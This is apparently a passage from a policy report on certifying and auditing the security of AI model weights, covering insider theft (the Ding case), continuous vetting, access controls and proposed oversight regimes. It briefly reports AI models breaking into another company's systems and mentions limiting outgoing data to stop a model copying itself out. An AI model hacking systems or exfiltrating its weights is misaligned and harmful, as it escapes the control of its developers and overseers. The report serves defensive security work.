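Any test result becomes less reliable as the developer changes its systems and attackers discover new flaws. AI is speeding up that discovery. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing how quickly people discover and exploit software flaws. Kovacs (2026), in a news report on the study, writes that the flaws AI finds are also more likely to let an attacker run code remotely.

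Security patches can also help attackers by showing where the flaws were. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reported in November that Google had discovered an AI framework designed to analyse patches and produce working attacks from them. A developer that waits for a monthly scan to find missing patches gives attackers weeks to use such a tool.

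Fast patching may not be enough either. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents could find a flaw from a rough idea of it. The programmer could have exploited the flaw well before a public patch was available. Until the patch came out, a developer could pass every check for missing patches and still be vulnerable.

As a simple model of how this affects a test result, suppose a test finds no way in, and new ways in then open at random, once every m months on average. The chance that none has opened t months after the test is e^(−t/m). The table compares two invented rates.

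| Time since the test | A new way in every 24 months | A new way in every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 88% | 61% |
| 12 months | 61% | 14% |
| 36 months | 22% | 0.2% |

If new ways to break in appear four times as often, a developer has to test four times as often to have the same confidence in its latest result. If it tests only every three years while new ways to break in appear at this faster rate, each result is almost worthless by the time of the next test.

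Continuous monitoring finds and closes some of these openings. If one appears every six months and the developer closes it in ten days, the system is open only about 5 per cent of the time. But an attacker watching for openings would still have about six chances in three years, and monitoring can't close a flaw that the defenders don't know about.

Defenders can use the same AI tools. Norges Bank, citing models such as Claude Mythos, expects AI to leave system owners less time to fix flaws in the near term, but also to improve monitoring, automate testing and speed up repairs. If automated testers become cheap enough, a developer could run a serious attack on its own systems every week. An independent tester would still need to check that those attacks were as good as the ones a state could mount.

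Evidence about hardware and physical design should stay valid longer than evidence about software. For example, a newly discovered software flaw does not let data through a hardware outflow cap any faster. An assessor would still have to check for other routes out and for changes to the hardware, but would not have to recalculate how long copying the weights would take whenever someone found a new software flaw.

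## Could either model reveal an insider?

A state that can't break into a developer's network may be able to recruit someone who works there. Insiders are harder to find than intruders because they already have permission to enter the building, log in and open files. The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, produced an unusually full public record of how an insider at an AI company took secrets and how long it took the company to notice.

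### What Ding took, and when Google noticed

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied confidential files for about 11 months, starting in May 2022. He pasted their contents into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors put the number of files at more than 500 in the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024) and more than 1,000 a year later.

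The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together, but they did not include model weights. Documents like these are small enough to pass through an outflow cap within minutes, while a set of weights is too large to paste into a notes app. The case is therefore better evidence of how well a company watches its trusted staff than of how someone would steal weights.

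Google had many of the safeguards that an assessor looks for. It required two-factor login, logged employees' file transfers, and limited the most sensitive files to staff whose jobs involved them. It also had software to monitor its network for certain outgoing transfers, and an alarm for when an employee's badge and login were used in different places. Ding's job gave him permission to read confidential files about the data centres.

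The table covers whether each kind of check could have revealed what the indictment describes. The monthly scan is the vulnerability scan that FedRAMP has used.

| What happened | Three-year assessment | Monthly scan | Behaviour monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to May 2023: Ding uploads more than 1,000 files | No, because he had permission to read them and the safeguards existed | No, because he exploited no software flaw | Possibly, from repeated uploads to a personal account, although his PDF method helped him avoid immediate detection |
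| June 2022: a Chinese start-up's offer to make him chief technology officer reaches him by email | No | No | Unlikely, unless he used Google's systems to discuss it |
| October 2022 to March 2023: he spends five months in China | No | No | Yes, but most travel is innocent |
| November 2023: he pitches his own start-up to investors in Beijing | No | No | No, though a search of public sources might |
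| 2 December 2023: he uploads more files while in China | No | No | Yes, and Google detected this within six days |
| 4 to 8 December 2023: a colleague scans his badge at the office while he is in China | No | No | Yes, from camera footage or a mismatch between badge and login |

When a Google investigator questioned him on 8 December, Ding said he had wanted a record of his own work. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and did not mention the earlier uploads or his Chinese companies. Later that month he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later Google learned of his pitch in Beijing, cut off his access and searched his network history. It then found the earlier uploads, 587 days after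 the first.

Google already had the records that exposed him. If it had searched them on 8 December instead of relying on his signature, it would presumably have found the uploads three weeks sooner, before he downloaded the files. A certifier could reasonably require companies to search an employee's full access history after any serious violation. It would also have to require them to keep logs for a long time, because the last of the main uploads was almost eight months old when Google searched.

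A three-yearly assessor who visited during those 587 days would probably have found the required safeguards in place and passed the company.

### The verdict and what it says about state spies

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge overturned the espionage counts but let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). To commit economic espionage, a person must intend the theft to benefit a foreign government or know that it will. The judge found that the evidence merely suggested Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

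On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Another engineer, who took more than 3,600 files, including missile-detection technology, received 46 months, according to the Justice Department. Thieves can't predict their punishment well, so a developer shouldn't rely on punishment to deter them.

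On this evidence, Ding was a self-interested employee, the kind of insider RAND places in OC3. Someone working for an intelligence service would probably avoid pitching a company at a public event or involving a colleague in faking his attendance. If Google took 19 months to discover what Ding had done, a trained spy could plausibly go undetected for longer.

### How the US government stopped waiting five or ten years

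Security clearances, which give people access to classified information, are the clearest case of a government replacing periodic checks with continuous ones. Investigators used to re-examine holders of a secret clearance every ten years and holders of a top secret clearance every five, according to the US defence department, now called the Department of War. Backlogs lengthened these intervals, and *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* cites a 2017 guide that put the top secret interval at six years.

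Under the new system, called continuous vetting, software repeatedly checks the names of clearance holders against criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA, 2022) also planned to add checks for foreign travel and suspicious financial activity. When the software finds a match, it alerts the agency. Staff confirm that the alert concerns the right person and is serious enough to pursue, then gather more facts. They may help the person resolve the problem, or suspend or revoke the clearance.

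The defence department had enrolled all of its clearance holders, about 3.6 million, by October 2021. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the reform, reports in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) that the agency stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026.

Continuous vetting finds some problems much earlier than periodic reinvestigation. In Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program*, the agency's director described an alert about a warrant for attempted murder. The alert arrived a day after the incident, five and a half years before the person's next reinvestigation. ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance Process* reports 19,000 alerts about 14,000 contractor employees during part of the 2021 fiscal year. About 8,000 of those employees had not reported the problem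 themselves, although the rules required it.

Most of those alerts concerned crime or money, which may make someone easier to recruit but are not evidence of spying. A well-paid engineer who spies because of their beliefs might never trigger one. Ten people with top secret clearances have been arrested for or convicted of espionage since 2023, and Biometric Update's *DHS’s personnel vetting, clearance process still plagued by problems* says it is unclear whether continuous vetting flagged any of them. Continuous vetting might have detected Ding's travel, but no database it checks would have recorded his uploads.

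Faster alerts have also shifted the delay to investigating them. Alerts awaiting investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The council rated the government's progress on managing personnel risk "Poor", citing delays in improving continuous vetting. ClearanceJobs reported in September that some people with unresolved alerts still work in trusted positions. Others are innocent but can't start a new job until someone closes their case.

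An AI developer could not copy this system on its own, because a private company can't search the government's terrorism records. Government vetting of AI staff, which RAND's 2025 proposals discuss, would fill part of that gap.

### Insider threat programmes

A federal regulation known as the NISPOM also requires companies with access to classified information to run an insider threat programme. The company appoints a senior official to lead the programme and trains cleared employees every year to recognise and report warning signs. It gathers relevant information from across the business, including personnel and security records, and monitors activity on its classified computer systems. The programme could connect events that look harmless separately, such as a long trip, an outside job and a series of uploads.

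The company inspects its own programme every year, and a senior manager certifies to the government in writing that it has done so. DCSA also sends staff to review the company's security, normally with notice, and rates it from "superior" to "unsatisfactory". Outsiders therefore check the continuous monitoring only periodically, much as in CMMC.

Reviewers can easily confirm that the official exists, that employees completed their training and that the monitoring software is running. It is harder to tell whether the team would notice a spy. A certifier could test this by arranging for a trusted employee to copy decoy files over several weeks without the team's knowledge, and checking whether and when anyone raised the alarm.

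The main gap for AI developers is that the monitoring requirement covers classified systems, while commercial model weights are normally stored on unclassified ones. A developer with some defence work could therefore earn a top rating without monitoring access to its weights.

### What an assessor can check directly

An assessor can't see whether an employee is loyal, but can see what the employee is able to do. Four safeguards are especially suitable for direct tests:

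| Safeguard | How to test it | Ways around it that the assessor should look for |
|---|---|---|
| Few people can read the weights | List every account with access, then try to open a decoy file from an account that should not have it | Administrators who can grant themselves access, and people who handle backups |
| Two people must approve any copy | Ask one engineer to export a decoy file alone | Emergency overrides, one person with two accounts, and anyone who can change the approval software alone |
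| Administrators cannot alter the logs | Ask an administrator to delete an entry | A second copy of the logs that the same administrators control |
| Access ends when someone leaves | Compare the dates on which people left with the dates on which their accounts closed | Shared passwords, unreturned laptops, and contractors missing from personnel records |

Giving fewer people access to the weights greatly reduces the risk of insider theft. Suppose each person has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of agreeing to steal the weights, independently of everyone else. With 1,000 people, the chance that at least one agrees is 63 per cent. With 20 people, it is 2 per cent. If a theft requires two of those 20 people, the chance that at least two agree is about 0.02 per cent, or one in 5,300.

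The last figure is optimistic, because a thief may recruit a colleague or ask for a favour. The employee who scanned Ding's badge told Google that Ding had requested it to make it look as if Ding was at the office. A busy engineer might approve an export just as readily. An assessor can measure this risk by submitting improper requests for decoy files and counting how many the approvers refuse.

The access count should include software as well as people, because AI agents working inside a company now pose a similar problem. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

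Rules that limit what one person can do are easier to verify than judgments of loyalty. If an engineer tries to export a decoy alone, the system either refuses or doesn't, and a second assessor can repeat the test. Nobody knows the error rate of a loyalty interview, because spies who pass may never be discovered. Loyalty can also change after the interview, for example if someone falls into debt or a foreign service threatens her family. A two-person rule still works in that case, and it binds executives as well as junior staff.

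Requiring a second approval slows down researchers who need to work closely with the weights. The developer can reduce the delay by requiring approval only for copying, and letting researchers run experiments through an interface that never releases the weights. A few people must still maintain that interface, so changes to its code need a second approver too.

Either certification model can use these tests. A visiting assessor can run all four within a few days, but access lists tend to grow as people change projects and keep their old permissions. A daily count of accounts that can read the weights would reveal that growth, and a thief who intercepted the count would learn very little from it. Someone independent would still have to confirm periodically that the count included every route to the weights.

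### False alarms

Behaviour monitoring is still useful for what the rules miss, but spies are so rare that most alarms will be false. Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees, one of whom is a spy. Each month, its monitoring has a 90 per cent chance of flagging the spy and a 1 per cent chance of flagging each innocent employee. It would flag about 50 innocent people a month, so a flagged employee would have less than a 2 per cent chance of being the spy. Over a year, the security team would have to deal with about 600 false alarms.

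A team in that position may start closing cases without much thought, and an alert about a real insider would look like the rest. Punishing everyone flagged would be worse, since more than 98 per cent would be innocent.

Limiting access makes the monitoring more accurate. If only 50 people, including the spy, can reach the weights, and the developer monitors just those 50, the monitoring flags about one innocent person every two months. A flagged employee then has a 65 per cent chance of being the spy. The developer can also set alarms for actions that honest engineers rarely take, such as trying to export the weights without approval, rather than for common ones such as working late.

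### Nationality, privacy and trust

Screening by nationality is unfair to the people it excludes and a poor way to find spies. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 employees have ties to a rival state, and each is five times as likely to be a spy as a colleague without such ties. Barring all 1,000 would still miss 44 per cent of spies, because the other group is four times as large. The developer would also lose at least 999 innocent employees, and a foreign service could respond by recruiting from the other 4,000.

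The concern about bias also arose in Ding's case. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports that in April 2025 the judge said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country. His remark was about the prosecutors' choice, not Google's monitoring, but employees from Ding's country could reasonably fear similar treatment at work. A two-person rule avoids this problem because it applies to everyone with access.

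Privacy is a stronger objection to vetting people than to monitoring files. Clearance holders accept checks on their debts and arrests as a condition of seeing government secrets. An AI developer might be able to justify the same checks for the few dozen staff who can copy the weights, but would find it hard to justify them for the thousands who never work with the weights. For those staff, the developer can log access to the weights without reading private messages or credit records.

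Monitoring can also damage the trust that security depends on. An employee under blackmail is more likely to tell the security team if she expects help instead of dismissal, and colleagues are often the first to notice that something is wrong. The 8,000 contractor employees who had not reported their own problems had a legal duty to do so, which suggests that such a duty is not enough. Developers could promise that staff who promptly report an approach by a foreign intelligence service will keep their jobs, even if they temporarily lose access to the weights.

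A system that reads staff messages to catch spies could also identify a whistleblower who reports a concealed theft to the authorities. A log limited to who opened or copied the weights would not show whom the whistleblower contacted.

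## What has been proposed and tried for AI developers?

Nobody yet runs a certification regime built for model weights. Researchers have designed several, the US Congress has ordered one for AI companies that supply the military, and two developers now let outside assessors work inside the company. Most of these designs combine periodic checks, continuous monitoring, and event-triggered checks, such as those after a break-in or the release of a new model. They differ in how much they rely on each and in who does the checking.

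### RAND's four options

Mitch and colleagues based their 2025 RAND study on existing US security regimes for cloud services, defence contractors, classified work, nuclear plants, health care, payment cards, chemical plants and the electricity grid. They also held 17 interviews, though few were with current employees of AI developers.

Many of the failures found in other security regimes had little to do with how often anyone checked compliance. Some electricity companies did not fully follow the industry's voluntary standards, and the industry body could not compel them to until a 2005 law gave it the power. The office that enforces HIPAA lost 30 per cent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and breaches rose. FedRAMP approved services so slowly that some agencies used unapproved ones. The cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants went more than ten years without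 an update, and the government's authority to enforce that programme expired in 2023. A regime for AI could manage with fewer staff because there are few leading developers, but its guidance would go out of date much sooner.

The RAND team then designed three regimes for AI, plus a fourth option that relies on voluntary cooperation.

| Option | Who must comply | Checks | Security | Compliance | Burden on industry |
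|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Every developer of high-risk models | Audits, incident and quarterly reports, vulnerability scans, government penetration tests, whistleblower reports | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Incident reports, vulnerability scans, periodic audits by an outside assessor | Medium | Medium | Medium |
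| Industry certification | Developers that choose to join | The same as for federal use | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Nobody | None required | Low | Low | None |

The ratings in the last three columns are the team's own judgments, because the team had too little public data on companies' security to say which existing regimes worked best. The "high" rating for security is a forecast based on the regulator's legal power and the strict standards it could set.

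### How the strictest option would work

The first option would require Congress to create a regulator inside the Department of Commerce. The regulator would sort models by the computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). For a model above 10^26 operations, the developer would have to plan a defence against state attackers and accept regular audits, government penetration tests and continuous reporting. Between 10^23 and 10^26, it would need only baseline safeguards and a yearly audit, and below 10^23 it would certify itself.

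These thresholds are illustrative, and computation is only a rough guide to how much a thief would want a model. As training becomes more efficient, a developer can match last year's largest model with less computation. The new model could then fall into the middle tier, where government testers do not try to steal models.

The required protection would correspond roughly to SL3 and SL4, so even this regime does not aim to stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states. The regulator would prescribe the basic safeguards in detail and state the harder requirements as outcomes, such as preventing sophisticated state attackers from copying the weights. An assessor has to infer from tests and the design whether that outcome has been achieved, whereas she could check a login rule directly. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that auditors' views of what is sufficient are subjective.

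Between audits, the developer would report any significant incident within 72 hours and send the regulator regular scan results. It would also file a quarterly report on lesser incidents and on measures such as how long it took to detect them. Inspectors would visit the site, interview staff and check whether practice matches the security plan. Testers from CISA or the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, would stage attacks on the developer's systems.

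The quarterly figure for detection time would probably be too low, because the developer can measure it only for intruders it has caught. Suppose it caught nine intruders after five days each, while a tenth intruder has been inside undetected for 400 days. The report would show an average of five days, but the true average is already over 44. The government's testers could provide a better figure, because they know when they got in.

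The proposal also allows more frequent inspections of developers that report repeated incidents. That makes sense if the incidents reveal carelessness, but developers with good detection also report more incidents. A regulator could avoid penalising good detection by giving equal scrutiny to developers that report almost nothing.

A developer that failed an audit would first get a corrective action plan, with perhaps 30 days to fix a critical failure. If it missed the deadline, it could be fined. An illustrative fine for the worst violations starts at $10 million and grows by $5 million a day, up to 2 per cent of annual revenue. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion would reach its cap of $200 million after 38 days. The regulator could also stop a developer from training or releasing models, which would probably worry a leading developer more than the fine.

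### The weaker options

The second option would extend FedRAMP to the AI developers themselves. Federal agencies already use several leading models through government-approved cloud services. Mitch and colleagues point out that developers can supply models this way without applying the full set of security controls to their internal development environments. The cloud service's certificate may therefore not cover the cluster where the developer trained the model and still keeps a copy.

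An industry body would use much the same checks, with weaker penalties. It could suspend a developer's certificate or publish the developer's failures, but developers could leave if they disliked the rules. The RAND team expects such a body to set more lenient standards so that companies would join, although its members would know the technology better than a new government office would.

Under the fourth option, the government would help willing developers with standards, intelligence, penetration testing and staff vetting. This could make the weights safer, but outsiders would have little evidence that it had.

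### Audit findings that expire

Private auditors, rather than a regulator, could do the checking, much as accountants audit companies' finances. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving such auditors deep access to confidential information about a developer's safety and security, and includes model theft among the risks to audit. It also proposes that audits cover the whole organisation, including models the company uses internally but has not released. This matters for protecting weights because a thief may want the unreleased models most.

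The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe the properties of one system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as the baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a wider view of the company's risks. Auditors assume less at the higher levels, and at AAL-4 they can rule out significant deception by the company.

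The top two levels are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, and Brundage and colleagues call for research and pilot audits to change that. For example, an auditor can check that model weights are well protected on a known server, but to rule out deception she would also have to show that the company keeps no copy on a server it never mentioned. Chips that sign a record of their own software would help her check the servers she knows about, but would not help her find others.

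A security level such as SL4 describes how strong a developer's defences are, while an assurance level such as AAL-2 describes how far to trust the person reporting on them. An AAL-4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a developer's weights are badly protected, so a useful certificate would have to give both levels.

Brundage and colleagues propose assessing things differently depending on how fast they change. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, in depth at set intervals. Major changes, such as a new release or a serious incident, would trigger a review. Automated monitoring would cover what changes quickly, including configuration drift.

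Each finding would also list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when an important one stopped being true. Suppose an auditor finds that a thief would need 185 days to copy a two-terabyte model out of the building, assuming an outflow cap of one megabit per second. If an engineer raises the cap to 100 megabits per second for a busy week, the copying time falls to 1.9 days and the finding should lapse. It should also lapse if researchers compress the model to a quarter of its size, because a thief could then copy it in 46 days even under the original cap.

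This is an improvement on a certificate that stays valid for three years whatever happens, but findings could lapse often. For example, a finding that depended on ten assumptions, each with a 5 per cent chance of failing in any month, would have a 40 per cent chance of lapsing within one month and a 79 per cent chance within three. Developers would press auditors to write looser assumptions, and readers might stop taking a lapse seriously. Separate findings for each safeguard would help, because a change to one safeguard would not invalidate the findings on the others.

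Somebody also has to notice when an assumption fails. If the developer's own script reports the outflow cap, a dishonest administrator could raise the cap and falsify the report to keep the finding in force. Findings would still need an ordinary expiry date, because no list of assumptions can include a software flaw that nobody has discovered.

Auditors would also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues propose rules against shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. They also call for research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models and so have some interest in a larger market for audits. This interest is a reason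 to read the recommendations with care, but it does not affect the case for having outsiders check a company's claims.

### What Congress ordered for the Pentagon's suppliers

Section 1513 of the US defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the defence secretary to develop a security framework for the AI systems the defence department acquires. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) explicitly includes model weights. The framework must address theft, insider threats, continuous monitoring and incident reporting, and the department must make it binding on contractors that develop, deploy, store or host the systems.

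The strictest tier must offer protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", the government's systems for intelligence, military command and classified information. That aim is more demanding than that of CMMC's highest level, which protects unclassified information. But the secretary must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development, so the final requirements could be much weaker.

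The framework might also leave out a developer's next model during the months when a rival would gain most from stealing it. The definition of covered technology includes AI systems that the department has acquired, along with the code, data and weights behind them, but the department would not yet have bought the next model.

Section 1513 requires the department to build on CMMC and other existing frameworks as far as feasible. According to *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the section sets no deadline for implementing the framework. The only date it sets is 16 June 2026, when a progress update to Congress was due. Neither the update nor the framework appears to have been published by early December.

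Four weeks after the update was due, the department suspended CMMC's outside assessments but kept contractors' security duties, as Robinson, Jefcoat and colleagues explain in *What Defense Contractors Should Know About DoD's Suspension of CMMC Phase 2* (2026). The department could therefore still add AI requirements to CMMC, but for now most developers would assess their own compliance. It could instead send its own assessors, who would have only a handful of leading developers to visit.

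A companion provision, section 1512, required a review of how the department secures its own AI systems. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, the findings were due by 31 August and were to include gaps in current practice and any extra powers the department needs.

### A signature every 90 days

Two senators proposed a narrower scheme in October. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that it would apply to companies that have AI deals with the defence department worth $100 million or more. They would have to tell the department about their security measures and who has access to their model weights. They would also have to report a theft of weights within 72 hours of discovering it, and a vulnerability within seven days of determining that it is serious. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify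 that the information they had submitted was still accurate and complete.

Vincent describes the bill's approach as continuous vetting, but the regular requirement is that an official sign a statement four times a year. CMMC requires a signed statement once a year, so the bill would shorten the time an official could leave a known fault unreported before having to disclose it or sign a false statement. Signing more often would not give the official better information about whether the statement is true. Vincent does not describe any requirement for an outsider to test the claims.

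The list of people with access is the most useful item for weight security, because an assessor can compare it with the developer's actual permissions. The list would also help a foreign intelligence service choose whom to recruit, so the department could inspect the names on the developer's premises and collect only the number of people with access each quarter.

A scheme that works through defence contracts covers only the companies that hold them. In May 2026 the department signed agreements with eight technology companies to use their AI on classified networks, but left out Anthropic after a dispute over military uses of its models. If that exclusion lasts, Anthropic, one of the leading developers, could be outside both section 1513 and the Senate bill.

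*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill published by Representative Trahan's office, defines unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their exfiltration, as a critical safety incident. Unlike the definitions in California and New York, the bill's definition does not require that anyone was hurt.

### The European code and the White House accord

The EU code of practice by Samwald and colleagues requires more than reports of weight theft. A developer that signs it must set a security goal that names the attackers its safeguards are meant to resist. These must include insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects. The goal therefore covers states only if the developer expects them to attack, and the developer has some room to decide how capable a state to plan for. It must also reassess its safety and security framework every 12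 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. An event triggers the earlier reassessment, but the developer judges whether that event has happened.

In the United States, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI) on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: the company sets up internal controls, an internal team checks that they work, an external auditor assesses them, and an independent board committee receives reports from all three.

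The accord had no dates until early December, when the White House published a schedule. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each agreed to do:

| By | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a staff team to watch over model safety, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical safeguards |
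| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum company standards for those safeguards, and try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance |

The auditors will thus be in place up to a month before the standards they are supposed to audit. That could be useful if they help to shape the standards, but each company writes its own, so the six auditors may each measure something different. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. The commitments are also voluntary, although Trump called the accord morally binding.

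As Mascellino describes the accord, its controls cover what models can do and how they behave, including whether they hack into other systems. He does not mention a duty to protect weights from theft. The two problems overlap, because a limit on outgoing data that stops a model from copying itself out would also slow a human thief. A company could ask its new auditor to check such limits, but it could also meet every deadline in the table without anyone examining its weight storage.

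A separate, unpublished federal framework for reviewing new models may protect weights more directly, but only for a short time. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), published in August, submitted models would reportedly spend a 30-day review in high-security environments, with detailed logs of access and limits on employees' use. A thief could wait for the review to end, and the developer would still need to protect any copies it kept elsewhere during the review.

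### Who does what, and when

The next table sets the main designs side by side. The RAND regime in the first row is the strictest one.

| Design | Periodic | Continuous | Event-triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitch and colleagues | Audits, government penetration tests, quarterly reports | Regular vulnerability scans | Incident reports within 72 hours, inspections after a whistleblower's report |
| Brundage and colleagues | In-depth audits of governance and safety culture | Automated checks of fast-changing systems | Reviews after major releases and serious incidents, and findings that lapse |
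| Section 1513 | CMMC assessments, if the department extends them to AI | Monitoring, on terms not yet public | Incident reports, on terms not yet public |
| Senate bill | Certification every 90 days | None described | Reports within 72 hours for incidents and seven days for vulnerabilities |
| EU code | Framework review every 12 months | The developer's own monitoring | Earlier review if the framework may be inadequate, theft reports within five days |
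| White House accord | External audit, at no stated interval | Internal monitoring of models | None described |

In nearly every row, the developer does the continuous monitoring itself, and outsiders take part only in the periodic assessments. Only the RAND regime specifies attacks by government testers. The proposal by Brundage and colleagues comes closest to connecting the two methods, because a result from the continuous checks can cancel a conclusion from the periodic ones.

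### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A company can also host embedded assessors, outside evaluators with lasting, employee-like access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given such access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks.

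In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope.

| | METR at Anthropic | Embedded assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto reports | Assessors publish independently |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
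| Delay | No power to delay announced | OpenAI can request delays |

It is unclear whether either arrangement covers weight security. All four organisations are known mainly for studying models' behaviour or inner workings, and finding a foreign intelligence service in a network takes different skills. Their access could still be useful, because someone who works in the company for months might hear that a logging server has been broken since spring, which a visiting assessor could easily miss. Staff also can't tidy up temporarily for someone who is always there.

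METR's published work at Anthropic shows the value and limits of this access. In November, METR estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An outsider with only public information could hardly have made this correction. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

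A developer would have even stronger grounds for redacting a report on weight security, because describing an unrepaired weakness would help a thief. Readers might then see only the assessor's conclusion. They could still learn a good deal if the agreement let the developer redact the location of a weakness, but not the fact that the assessor found it or how long it went unrepaired. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

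Assessors with long-term access may become reluctant to embarrass the security team they work with every day, so the assessors' employer would need to rotate them. Each one is also another insider whom a state could recruit, so embedded assessors, like visiting ones, should not be able to copy the weights.

No outside audit of a leading developer's weight security seems to have been published by early December 2026. Some developers pay for outside penetration tests, according to Mitch and colleagues, but if the results are never made public, they can reassure only the company. Brundage and colleagues note that assessments based on confidential access usually rest on private contracts, and that developers can strongly influence when these assessments happen, what they cover and whether they are published. For example, a developer could commission three tests and mention only the one that went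 well.

Published audits would also be hard to compare at first. Mitch and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on a mix of standards in their security frameworks, including NIST's catalogue of controls, SOC 2 and RAND's report on model weights. Two developers could each pass an audit against their chosen standards while protecting their weights to very different levels.
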